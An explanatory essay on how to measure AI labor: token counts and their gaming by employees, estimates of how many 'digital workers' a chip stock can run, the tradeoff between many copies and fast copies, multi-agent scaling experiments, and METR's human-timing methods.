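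Alphabet's published token totals don't show how much more work the models did, because each total is the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens per task, and Alphabet didn't publish those two numbers separately. If tokens per task stayed the same, customers ran 4.6 times as many tasks. Du and colleagues cite a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that the length of reasoning models' outputs was growing about fivefold a year. If tokens per task grew at that rate, the number of tasks would have fallen by about 8%. The estimate covers benchmark answers, while Alphabet's total probably includes input as well. Neither extreme is likely, but the published totals don't rule out either one.

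Other reported token volumes are also hard to interpret. OpenRouter handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September 2026, 20 times as many as at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). Some of that growth could have come from customers who used to buy the same models elsewhere. Google reported that Gemini 4 Neon passed 100 trillion tokens less than three weeks after its launch. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) notes that this total measures use and doesn't by itself show revenue, since prices differ for text sent, text generated and cached text.

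Growth in tokens is fairly good evidence that customers are using more inference. Every token takes some chip time, although cached ones take much less, so these totals interest people who plan data centers. The totals are also some evidence that customers find the results worth paying for, at least when the people paying decide how much to use.

### When token use becomes a target

Inside large companies, the people using tokens often don't pay for them, and in 2026 some were competing to use the most. One Meta employee set up a leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", which ranked some 85,000 colleagues by token use. Fortune (2026) reported that they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times that average. Fortune calculated that the top user's tokens could have cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million, but if most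 were cached input, as is usual for agents, the bill would have been several times smaller.

Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their token totals. Subtler ways include choosing the highest effort setting for easy questions or never clearing an agent's history. Either one increases the tokens per task without necessarily improving the answer. Fortune connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

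Amazon told its staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers were watching it anyway. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". According to Fortune, citing the Financial Times, companies including Meta and Amazon dropped their internal tracking after employees used AI for useless tasks, but Meta said the employee who built its leaderboard took it down without being asked.

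Rewarding token use may still make sense, because most people won't change how they work without some incentive, and a leaderboard may get them to try tools that turn out to be useful. The Decoder reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. It also reports a claim by Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, that one top engineer spends as much on tokens as he earns and has increased his output tenfold. But Huang has a commercial interest in token use, because Nvidia sells the chips that generate tokens. Bosworth's example is also weak evidence about Meta's other 85,000 employees, because it describes one unusually good engineer.

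An engineer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* suspected that Meta wanted more AI use because records of real work could help train its next coding model. If so, the leaderboard may have served its purpose. But when a company wants more AI use, for whatever reason, a rising token count shows only that people responded to the incentive, not that they got more done.

### Where token counts work

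Token counts are easy to collect because software records them automatically. They are also objective, since two people who apply the same rules to the same log will get the same total, and nobody has to estimate how long a person would have taken.

Token counts can track the amount of work reasonably well when a company keeps the model version, effort setting and surrounding software the same, the mix of tasks is steady, and nobody gains by raising the count. If an insurer uses one unchanged agent to process claims, and its token use rises from 40 billion in March to 52 billion in April, the agent probably processed about 30% more claims. The insurer can check this against the number of claims. If tokens per claim have jumped, the agent may be stuck in a loop or the claims may have become harder.

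A character-based count like OpenRouter's makes the comparison less sensitive to a change of tokenizer, but it can't correct for longer or shorter reasoning. When the insurer changes models, it can run both on the same sample of claims and compare how many tokens each uses per correctly processed claim. If the new model uses 0.35 times as many, the insurer can divide the new model's token totals by 0.35 to make them comparable with the old model's.

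## How many digital workers can a given stock of chips run?

To estimate capacity, a forecaster divides the number of tokens that a stock of chips could produce in a day by the number that count as one person's day of work:

workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens per worker-day

Companies rarely publish the first number, so forecasters usually have to calculate it as well:

tokens per day = chips × peak speed × utilization × 86,400 ÷ operations per token

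Peak speed is the most arithmetic operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilization is the share of that speed a chip reaches in practice. The number 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

### Epoch AI's 7 million

In October 2025, Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI and GPT-5. It estimated from press reports that OpenAI's total stock was about 1.1 million *H100-equivalents* (computing capacity expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips). About 44% of that, or roughly 480,000, went to inference.

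An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low numerical precision common in inference, so 480,000 of them would perform 8 × 10^25 operations a day at full speed. Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 5% to 30% and estimated about 10^25 operations a day, which is 12% of that maximum.

A model's *parameters* are the numbers it learns in training. Generating a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter the model uses. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, which means 100 to 600 billion operations:

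10^25 ÷ (1 to 6 × 10^11) ≈ 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day

As a cross-check, it estimated the total from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would have reached about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Software that calls OpenAI's models directly might add a quarter as much, for a total of 20 trillion. Blending the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

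Epoch AI thought this estimate was in the right range because Google's models were processing about 35 trillion tokens a day. But Google's total very likely includes input tokens, which weakens the comparison. If the models processed eight input tokens for every output token, they generated only about 4 trillion tokens a day.

The last step is to divide 19 trillion by a token exchange rate:

| Exchange rate | Tokens per worker-day | Digital workers |
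|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 on METR tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on METR tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Combined estimate | about 2.7 million (implied) | 7 million |

The combined estimate has a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million digital workers. Its median is near the middle of the task-based range, so including thinking speed seems to have widened the interval more than it raised the median.

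The estimate of 7 million digital workers is based on tokens that GPT-5 was already generating, mostly for people chatting with it. If the chips could produce no more than 20 trillion tokens a day, OpenAI would have had to turn those people away to use the chips for other work, but if they could produce 100 trillion, four fifths of their capacity was spare. The estimate covers only tasks GPT-5 could already do, not whole jobs.

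### Earlier population estimates

A company can run a new model on the chips that trained it. On this basis, Davidson calculated in 2023 that GPT-4's training chips could run 300,000 copies of it. Davidson estimated that training took 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10^18 operations a second. At 10^12 operations per token, the same chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies producing 10 tokens a second each.

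The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one, for a large model or a small one. Chips that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in 115 days could therefore generate 30 trillion tokens in the next 115. In general,

copies = 3D ÷ (t × r)

where D is the number of tokens in the training text, t the length of training in seconds and r the number of tokens per second that counts as one copy. Davidson assumed that each new generation of GPT would train on ten times as much text, so the forecast rose to 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

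Two errors in the GPT-4 figure may partly offset each other. Chips usually run at higher utilization in training than in inference, which would make 300,000 too high. But GPT-4 reportedly used only a fraction of its parameters for each token. That could cut the computation to about 350 billion operations per token and make the figure too low by a factor of three.

Aschenbrenner started from prices instead. In a footnote in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he supposes that a leading company will have tens of millions of A100s, an older Nvidia chip, by 2027. Each costs about $1 an hour to run. GPT-4 Turbo cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens, so $1 bought 33,000 tokens, and the whole fleet could generate about 1 trillion tokens an hour. At 6,000 tokens per human hour, that matches the output of close to 200 million people. Keeping half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million.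 The calculation assumes that much more capable models will cost about as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo did, because gains in efficiency will offset growth in size.

Amodei gives no calculation, but his reasoning resembles Davidson's. He argues that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it, on clusters of the size expected by about 2027. Each instance would work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If speed and number of copies are interchangeable, a million copies would do the work of 10 to 100 million people.

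These counts also assume different working days. Davidson's copies and Aschenbrenner's researchers run 24 hours a day, while Epoch AI's digital worker does eight hours of work a day. The table shows all the counts as eight-hour workers, first at each forecaster's own exchange rate and then at the 2.7 million tokens a day implied by the 7 million figure.

| Estimate | Tokens per day | Published count | 8-hour workers, own rate | 8-hour workers, common rate |
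|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 in 2023 | 260 billion | 300,000 | 900,000 | 96,000 |
| Aschenbrenner, fleet of 2027 | 12 trillion | 100 million | 250 million | 4.4 million |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 19 trillion | 7 million | 7 million | 7 million |

By these estimates, OpenAI was already generating more tokens in 2025 than Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers would in 2027. Epoch AI's headcount is one-fourteenth of Aschenbrenner's because Epoch AI counts far more tokens as a day's work. Aschenbrenner's lower count might still suit the systems he had in mind, which would match expert researchers and might do more with each token than GPT-5.

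### Five ways to count future systems

Even forecasters who agree on an exchange rate can get very different headcounts. A project written for a course on AI safety, after the three forecasts above, used five methods to estimate how many human-level systems one developer could run. For a system trained in 2030, with a person counted as 13.3 tokens a second, the first four methods gave these results:

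| Assumption | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Cost per token grows in proportion to training computation, using GPT-3's ratio | 7,800 |
| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |
| Each system needs as much computation as a human brain | 22 million |
| Each of about 100 million H100-equivalents generates 2.56 tokens a second | 20 million |

The lowest figure comes from using GPT-3's ratio, which amounts to assuming that the 2030 system trains on as little text as GPT-3 did, about 300 billion tokens. For a 100-day training run, the formula for Davidson's method then gives 7,800 copies. That assumption is very pessimistic, since developers have greatly increased the amount of training text. The highest figure is too optimistic, because it rests on the assumption that a model trained with 9,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 would need no more computation per token than GPT-4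 does.

The fifth method divides the other results by 10 to 10,000, in case the systems need more tokens than a person to do the same work. This replaces a language rate with a task rate. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as estimated from a person's thinking speed. A divisor of 10 therefore has some support, but 10,000 seems extreme for such work.

For current chips, the brain method gives about 100,000 workers on Epoch AI's inputs, one-seventieth of the 7 million that a task rate gives. Part of the gap again comes from the length of the working day. If a brain counts as a worker for only eight hours a day, the same chips match about 350,000 workers, and the ratio falls to 20.

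The rest of the gap arises because hardware with about as much computing power as a human brain generates far more tokens in eight hours than GPT-5 needs for a day's work. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* equates that computing power with one H100.

### Why chips rarely run at full speed

Utilization is low largely because chips spend much of their time moving data. Inference has two stages. In *prefill*, the chips process all of a request's input at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. In *decoding*, they generate the output one token at a time and have to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token, so the arithmetic units are idle for much of this stage.

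Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading all of them takes 0.87 milliseconds. Writing 1,000 tokens means reading them 1,000 times, or 0.87 seconds, but the chips can serve many users with each reading. If B users each submit 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the time in milliseconds is roughly

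max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

The first term is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data. The two can overlap, so the longer one determines the total time. With 100 users, the rack takes 919 milliseconds and generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, it generates 667,000 a second. Adding more users beyond that point doesn't increase output, because arithmetic has become the limit. The same rack could therefore supply six times as many digital workers if enough requests arrive at the same time.

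Long inputs reduce the number of tokens a rack can generate, because during decoding the chips also have to reread a user's whole cache for each new token. An 8,000-token input takes up about 280 megabytes of cache per user. A 128,000-token input would take up about 4.5 gigabytes, so reading the caches of about 110 users would take as long as reading the model. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, bases its count of research agents on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read and write their memory, rather than on arithmetic speed.

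Real systems also fall short of these theoretical speeds. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and concluded that chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. Accounting for these shortfalls and for small delays at each step cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

### World capacity in 2026

The same analysis estimates how many tokens a second the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could have generated at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The table below converts the results into eight-hour workers at two rates. The first is the 2.7 million tokens a day implied by the OpenAI estimate, treated as output. The second is 15 million tokens a day of input and output combined, from the middle of the range for analyst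 work. Both rates come from other companies' models, so the numbers of workers are only illustrative.

| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second | Workers, output rate | Workers, total rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 640 million | 1 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 190 million | 900 million |
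| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 16 million | 370 million |

Output falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, but the total number of tokens processed falls less than threefold. An exchange rate based on output alone is therefore very sensitive to how much the agents read. Epoch AI cites evidence that coding agents' requests average around 25,000 input tokens, and says coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand.

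The last row may understate capacity for agents. The analysis treats every request as new, but an agent mostly rereads its own history, and the chips can skip much of the prefill if that history is still in the cache. However, SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations take up a lot of the chips' memory, so operators have to move cached text to slower storage and send each request to a chip that can reach the right cache. The capacity gained from caching depends on how well their software does this.

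Comparing costs gives an estimate without counting tokens. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimates from METR's tests that about $80 of model use did the work of 13 hours of human labor, or roughly $6 an hour. That was about half the hourly price of an H100 on Amazon's cloud service, so half an H100-hour counts as one hour of expert work. At the end of 2024 the world had about 4 million H100-equivalents, which could do 8 million hours of expert work every hour. Milkweed compares this with a billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could add only about 1% to their number, even if it could do all of their work.

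That comparison understates the chips' capacity, because they can run 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,080. In full-time equivalents, 8 million hours of work per hour is about 34 million workers, or 3.4% of the billion. The price of the chips matters just as much. If an H100 cost $3 an hour instead of the implied $12, $6 would buy two hours instead of half an hour, and the same chips would equal a quarter as many workers.

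By January 2026 the world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At half an H100-hour per expert hour, that would be about 126 million full-time workers. No single company could deploy them all, and Epoch AI thinks the leading AI developers use less than half of AI computing capacity. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI says it divided them roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Assuming about 850,000 for inference instead of 480,000, and changing nothing else, raises the estimate from 7 million digital workers to about 12 million.

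Milkweed expected falling costs to increase capacity much faster, enough to match 10% of knowledge workers in 2026 and all of them in 2027. The evidence is that the price of GPT-4-level output fell from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in under two years. But those savings apply to work that GPT-4 could do. Expert work often needs newer models, which can cost more per token and use more tokens per task, so the forecast is probably too fast.

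More recent data show the capacity to run agents growing faster than the stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Demand may be growing even faster. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing roughly tenfold a year, though on imperfect evidence. If that continues, other users will already be paying for much of the capacity that is counted as available in a headcount of digital workers.

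### Which inputs matter most

For the OpenAI estimate, Epoch AI gives a range for each of the main inputs:

| Input | Range | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|
| Total stock of chips | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 1.75 |
| Utilization | 5% to 30% | 6 |
| Operations per token | 100 to 600 billion | 6 |
| Tokens per worker-day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 |

If the four inputs are independent and their ranges are equally likely to contain the true values, the exchange rate accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the result, and the number of chips accounts for about 2%. Under these assumptions, the high end of the estimate is about 80 times the low end. In the published interval, the high end is 750 times the low end, so that interval must allow for other uncertainty.

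Knowing exactly how many chips OpenAI has would therefore hardly narrow the estimate. If the company published the number of tokens GPT-5 generated each day, nobody would need to guess the first three inputs. But even if that number were exactly 19 trillion, the number of digital workers could still be anywhere from 2.4 million to 80 million.

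## Do many copies do the work of one faster worker?

Forecasters often multiply the number of copies by their speed, so that a million copies working at 10 times human speed count as 10 million people. The result is a fair measure of how much text the copies generate, but it is a poor guide to how soon they will finish a job, because some steps can't start until others end and because a second copy adds nothing when it has the same idea as the first.

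Suppose a project would take one person 100 hours. The first 20 hours go to steps that must be done in order, and any number of workers can share the other 80. One copy working at ten times human speed finishes in 10 hours. Ten copies at human speed need 28 hours, 20 for the ordered steps and 8 for the rest. A thousand copies at human speed still need just over 20. In a count of human-equivalent workers, the one fast copy and the ten slower copies both equal ten workers.

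Forecasters usually allow for this by putting an exponent, λ (lambda), on the number of copies:

effective labor = speed × copies^λ

When the exponent λ is 1, doubling the number of copies doubles the effective labor. At λ = 0.5, doubling it takes four times as many copies, and at λ = 0 extra copies add nothing. Speed has no such exponent, because a worker who does everything twice as fast finishes any sequence of steps in half the time. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a study by the research organization Forethought of how fast AI might improve once it automates its own research, uses a λ of 0.6, on the grounds that "nine women can't make a baby in a month". At that value, a thousand copies do the work of about 63. Forethought adds in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence for the number.

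A single exponent is also a simplification. In the 100-hour project, λ is about 0.55 when going from one copy to ten, but only 0.07 when going from ten to a thousand.

### Working around the clock

A copy that runs all 8,760 hours of the year counts as 4.2 full-time workers even at human speed. Longer days account for a factor of three, and working through weekends and holidays accounts for the rest.

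The copy reaches that factor only if it always has something to do. Suppose a researcher spends 8 hours designing an experiment, which then runs for 16 hours overnight. The researcher gets through about 260 experiments a year, one per working day. A copy at human speed also thinks for 8 hours and waits for 16. Its only advantage is that it works weekends and holidays, so it gets through 365 experiments a year, or 1.4 times as many as the researcher.

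If the copy thinks ten times as fast, each round takes 16.8 hours, which allows about 520 rounds a year. Measured by hours and speed, this copy counts as 42 workers, but it completes only twice as many sequential experiments as one person.

It could work on something else while it waits, or run several experiments at once if there are enough chips for them. AI 2027 predicts that those chips will run short. In its forecast for 2027, a leading company uses only 6% of its computing capacity to run AI researchers, because a larger share would leave too little for their experiments. By the end of that year, experiments take up 35%. Waiting for people also causes delays. An agent that needs an answer from its user at 6 p.m. may make no progress until morning.

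### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

A company can also choose between copies and speed when it sets up its chips. AI 2027's compute forecast calculates this tradeoff for 1,000 of the specialized inference chips it expects a leading company to have in 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read it at 720 terabytes a second. The chips run a model with 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes.

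To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on every chip and fills the remaining memory with the copies' caches. After 1.8 terabytes are set aside for other purposes, each chip has 11 terabytes left, enough for 440 copies with histories of 20,000 tokens each, so the 1,000 chips hold 440,000 copies. For the copies on a chip to write one more token each, the chip reads the parameters and all 440 caches, or 16 terabytes. Each copy therefore writes 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens a second.

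To run fast copies instead, the company spreads the model over ten chips, which read different parts of it at the same time, and lets only ten copies share it. Together, the chips read 7,200 terabytes a second. They must read about 5.3 terabytes to produce one new token for every copy, so each copy gets about 1,350 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips form 100 such groups, which run 1,000 copies in total. This works only if the chips can pass intermediate results to one another without delay. AI 2027 predicts that communication would slow every token if the model were spread over all 1,000 chips.

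The slow copies generate about 15 times as many tokens in total, because 440 of them share each reading of the parameters. Each of their tokens requires 36 gigabytes of reading, compared with about 530 for the fast copies.

The table applies the formula for effective labor to both setups and, in the middle row, to a compromise with groups of ten chips that each serve 100 copies. It is an illustration, and its units are meaningful only relative to one another.

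| Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Effective labor, λ = 0.5 | Effective labor, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million | 29,900 | 109,000 |
| 10,000 | 960 | 9.6 million | 96,000 | 241,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million | 42,700 | 85,200 |

At λ = 0.5, the 1,000 fast copies do 43% more than the 440,000 slow ones, despite generating a fifteenth as many tokens. At Forethought's 0.6, they do 22% less. The two tie at a λ of about 0.56, and nobody knows λ precisely enough to say whether the true value is above or below that. The company doesn't need to know, because the compromise beats both extremes for any λ between about 0.15 and 0.8. The leading company in AI 2027's scenario also chooses a compromise. In early 2027 it has 4,000 of these chips and runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, about 20 times human thinking speed. AI 2027 predicts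 that companies will shift somewhat towards speed in 2028, as extra copies become less useful.

The figure of 440,000 copies is probably too high, because the calculation accounts only for memory. Generating a token using 10 trillion parameters takes about 2 × 10^13 operations, so generating 19.8 million tokens a second would take about 4 × 10^20 operations a second. AI 2027 rates the 1,000 chips as equal to 100,000 H100s, which have a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10^20 operations a second at the precision common in inference. Even if the lower precision that AI 2027 assumes doubled the new chips' speed, they would have to run at 100% of their peak to generate that many tokens.

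### Is there a ceiling on useful copies?

If λ is constant and above zero, a company can make progress as fast as it likes by adding enough copies. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let more engineers help, since they could test many changes at once.

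Trammell calls such tools *parallelization technology*. They include anything that helps people or AI systems divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. At any given time,

usable research effort = the smaller of (research inputs, ceiling set by parallelization technology)

This matters most for AI that improves itself, where better AI provides more research effort, which produces better AI. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

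- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, it never gets in the way, and the usual forecasts stand.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once, without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

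Trammell doesn't estimate which case applies. The argument for some ceiling seems strong, though, because experiments have steps that must happen in order, such as the stages of a training run. More chips let a company do more runs at once, but they don't necessarily make any one run shorter.

The other reason for a ceiling is that copies of a model tend to think alike. Trammell supposes that every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein. The copies would still have the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

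But being alike also makes copies easy to coordinate. A new copy can start with everything the others know about a project, so nobody has to spend months training it. Forethought suggests that copies might even exchange their *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it works, instead of putting everything into words. It guesses that better coordination could be worth a factor of 3 to 10. Trammell accepts that automation could bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but points out that this number would still be limited. Trammell also expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

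Copies also stay equally good as their number grows, whereas a company that hires a thousand more engineers has to accept weaker candidates as it goes. If a λ estimated from human research partly reflects that decline in quality, it would be too low for AI. But the thousandth copy probably won't notice anything the first 999 missed, as a thousandth engineer might.

Both sides can cite experiments. *Athanor* (2026), which describes a system for automating part of AI training, summarizes earlier work on teams of agents. That work found that agents with the same model, software and context behave alike, but that identical agents sharing a workspace still do better than independent ones if a verifier shows them whose progress to build on.

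### Experiments with more agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, came close to directly comparing copies with serial work. They gave single agents and small teams the same total budget, so an agent working alone could take more steps in sequence. Across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, the teams did 0.3% worse on average, but results varied enormously. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than single agents, because one agent could read company filings while others followed the news or assessed operations.

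On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Crafting an item might take three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. Teams divided this work among a researcher, an inventory checker and a crafter, although only the crafter had anything useful to do. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones may be better at recognizing when a job isn't worth dividing.

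Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran up to 100 agents on 12 long tasks, such as speeding up chip code and writing formal proofs. In the simplest setup, the agents worked independently for 12 hours and an automatic scorer picked the best result. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N is roughly

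μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. Exact calculation puts the best of 10 about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 about 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. In the experiments, 50 agents already achieved 81% to 100% of the gain from 100.

Agents that shared notes on a forum did better, but only up to a certain team size. Wang and colleagues tried larger teams on four tasks, and on all four a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Agents quickly copied a teammate's best solution, which helped small teams but led large ones to settle on a single approach. The evidence on large teams is limited, with one to five runs per size, and the forum's index showed agents in the largest teams only the newest and unread posts. Still, it supports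 Trammell's idea that the ceiling can move, since 100 agents achieved more when the researchers split them into smaller teams.

One result counts against the formula for effective labor. On a machine learning task, Wang and colleagues let single agents work for 12 hours instead of 6, and the average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents sharing notes for 6 hours gained 5.4 points. An agent running twice as fast for 6 hours would complete about as many steps as the 12-hour agent, so doubling the speed might have barely raised the score on this task, even though it doubles effective labor in the formula. This was one task and one fairly small model, but it suggests that speed can have diminishing returns as well.

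In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents developed control programs for robots, with one robot per agent. Going from one agent to eight cut the time to learn to push a block into place from about five hours to two, and the time to learn to insert pins into holes from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight agents were therefore roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as one, which gives a rough λ of 0.4 for robotics. The eight agents spent more of their time reading about one another's work and less operating the robots. They also used many more tokens in total, so a count based on tokens would have risen much faster than progress did.

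Other tests also found costs from adding agents:

- In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy on algebra questions was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight.
- *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that going from 10 agents to 20 raised total output for most models but made nearly all of them less efficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%.
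- Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had 1 to 32 agents build web applications, and tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. But total tokens kept rising, so a single agent used the fewest tokens to build the same application. The comparison doesn't cover how good the applications were.

Trammell proposes a more direct experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Repeating this with better coordination tools would show how much the tools raise the ceiling. *AutoScientists* (2026) uses a similar problem. Its agents organized themselves into three teams to work on a small model's architecture, optimizer and training schedule, and tested ideas in five-minute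 training runs. They found seven improvements across several lines of research, while a single agent could pursue only one line at a time. This result is encouraging for parallel work, but estimating λ or a ceiling requires results from many group sizes.

### 880,000 agent-hours on one problem

The largest run with published figures is OpenAI's solution of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its agents proved that a smooth flow, pushed by a smooth outside force, can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof involved about 10,000 agents running at once, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started:

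10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours, or about 420 working years of 2,080 hours

This is an upper figure, because OpenAI moved some of the agents over from other problems partway through.

The 420 years measure running time, which would have been longer on slower chips, rather than the amount of mathematics done. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. That is about 2,100 working years at Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed, 240,000 tokens a day, but about 185 at the 2.7 million a day implied by its count of 7 million digital workers.

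The run also doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents contributed, because OpenAI reported no comparison with a smaller group. OpenAI's account suggests that organization mattered. The company encouraged different groups to try different approaches and later used Codex to pass the most useful insights between them. This arrangement resembles, on a far larger scale, the separate small teams that worked best for Wang and colleagues.

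Part of the work also had to happen in order. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents it moved to Navier–Stokes. The Euler result took at most 5,000 agent-hours, which is 2.4 working years and less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total. If the Navier–Stokes proof depended on that result, adding another 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes on the first day might not have brought the proof much sooner.

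Expressing the proof in human hours would require estimating how long mathematicians would have taken to find it. The question had been open for about 90 years, and nobody knows whether mathematicians were five or fifty years away from an answer.

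## How are completed tasks converted into human hours?

For ordinary work, an analyst can list the tasks the AI completed, find or estimate how long a person would have needed for each, and add up the hours. This method doesn't require token counts or running time. Most work is easier to estimate this way than a mathematical problem that stayed open for 90 years.

Suppose an agent fixes 300 bugs that would each take a person 40 minutes and writes 20 reports that would each take 6 hours:

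300 × 40 minutes + 20 × 6 hours = 200 + 120 = 320 hours, or 40 workdays

This total doesn't change when the company buys faster chips or switches to a model that uses a third as many tokens. But it depends on the 40-minute and 6-hour figures, and nobody timed a person doing these tasks. Researchers have tried timing people on similar tasks and having a model estimate the hours from chat conversations or from the logs of coding agents.

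### Timing people

The most careful human timings come from METR's tests of AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) covers 170 tasks that take people from a second to 30 hours, and draws on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR's staff did the tasks that take less than a minute. For the longer ones, METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times.

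For most tasks, the official length is the *geometric mean* of the successful attempts' completion times, found by multiplying the n completion times together and taking the nth root. If three people need 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.7. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it better predicts whether a model will succeed. It is less suitable for adding up labor, because a company that has many people do the task pays for the ordinary average number of hours per person.

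The ordinary average of people's completion times could be about 40% above the geometric mean. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that an error as large as the typical spread between people would move models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 40% figure assumes that this factor is one standard deviation and that the times form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

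Leaving out failed attempts also shortens the official times. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Suppose three people finish a task in 4 hours each and three others give up after 2. METR would call it a 4-hour task, but the six people spent 18 hours on three successes, or 6 hours per success. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The right correction for labor may be smaller, because METR's pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to something they could finish, which employees usually can't do.

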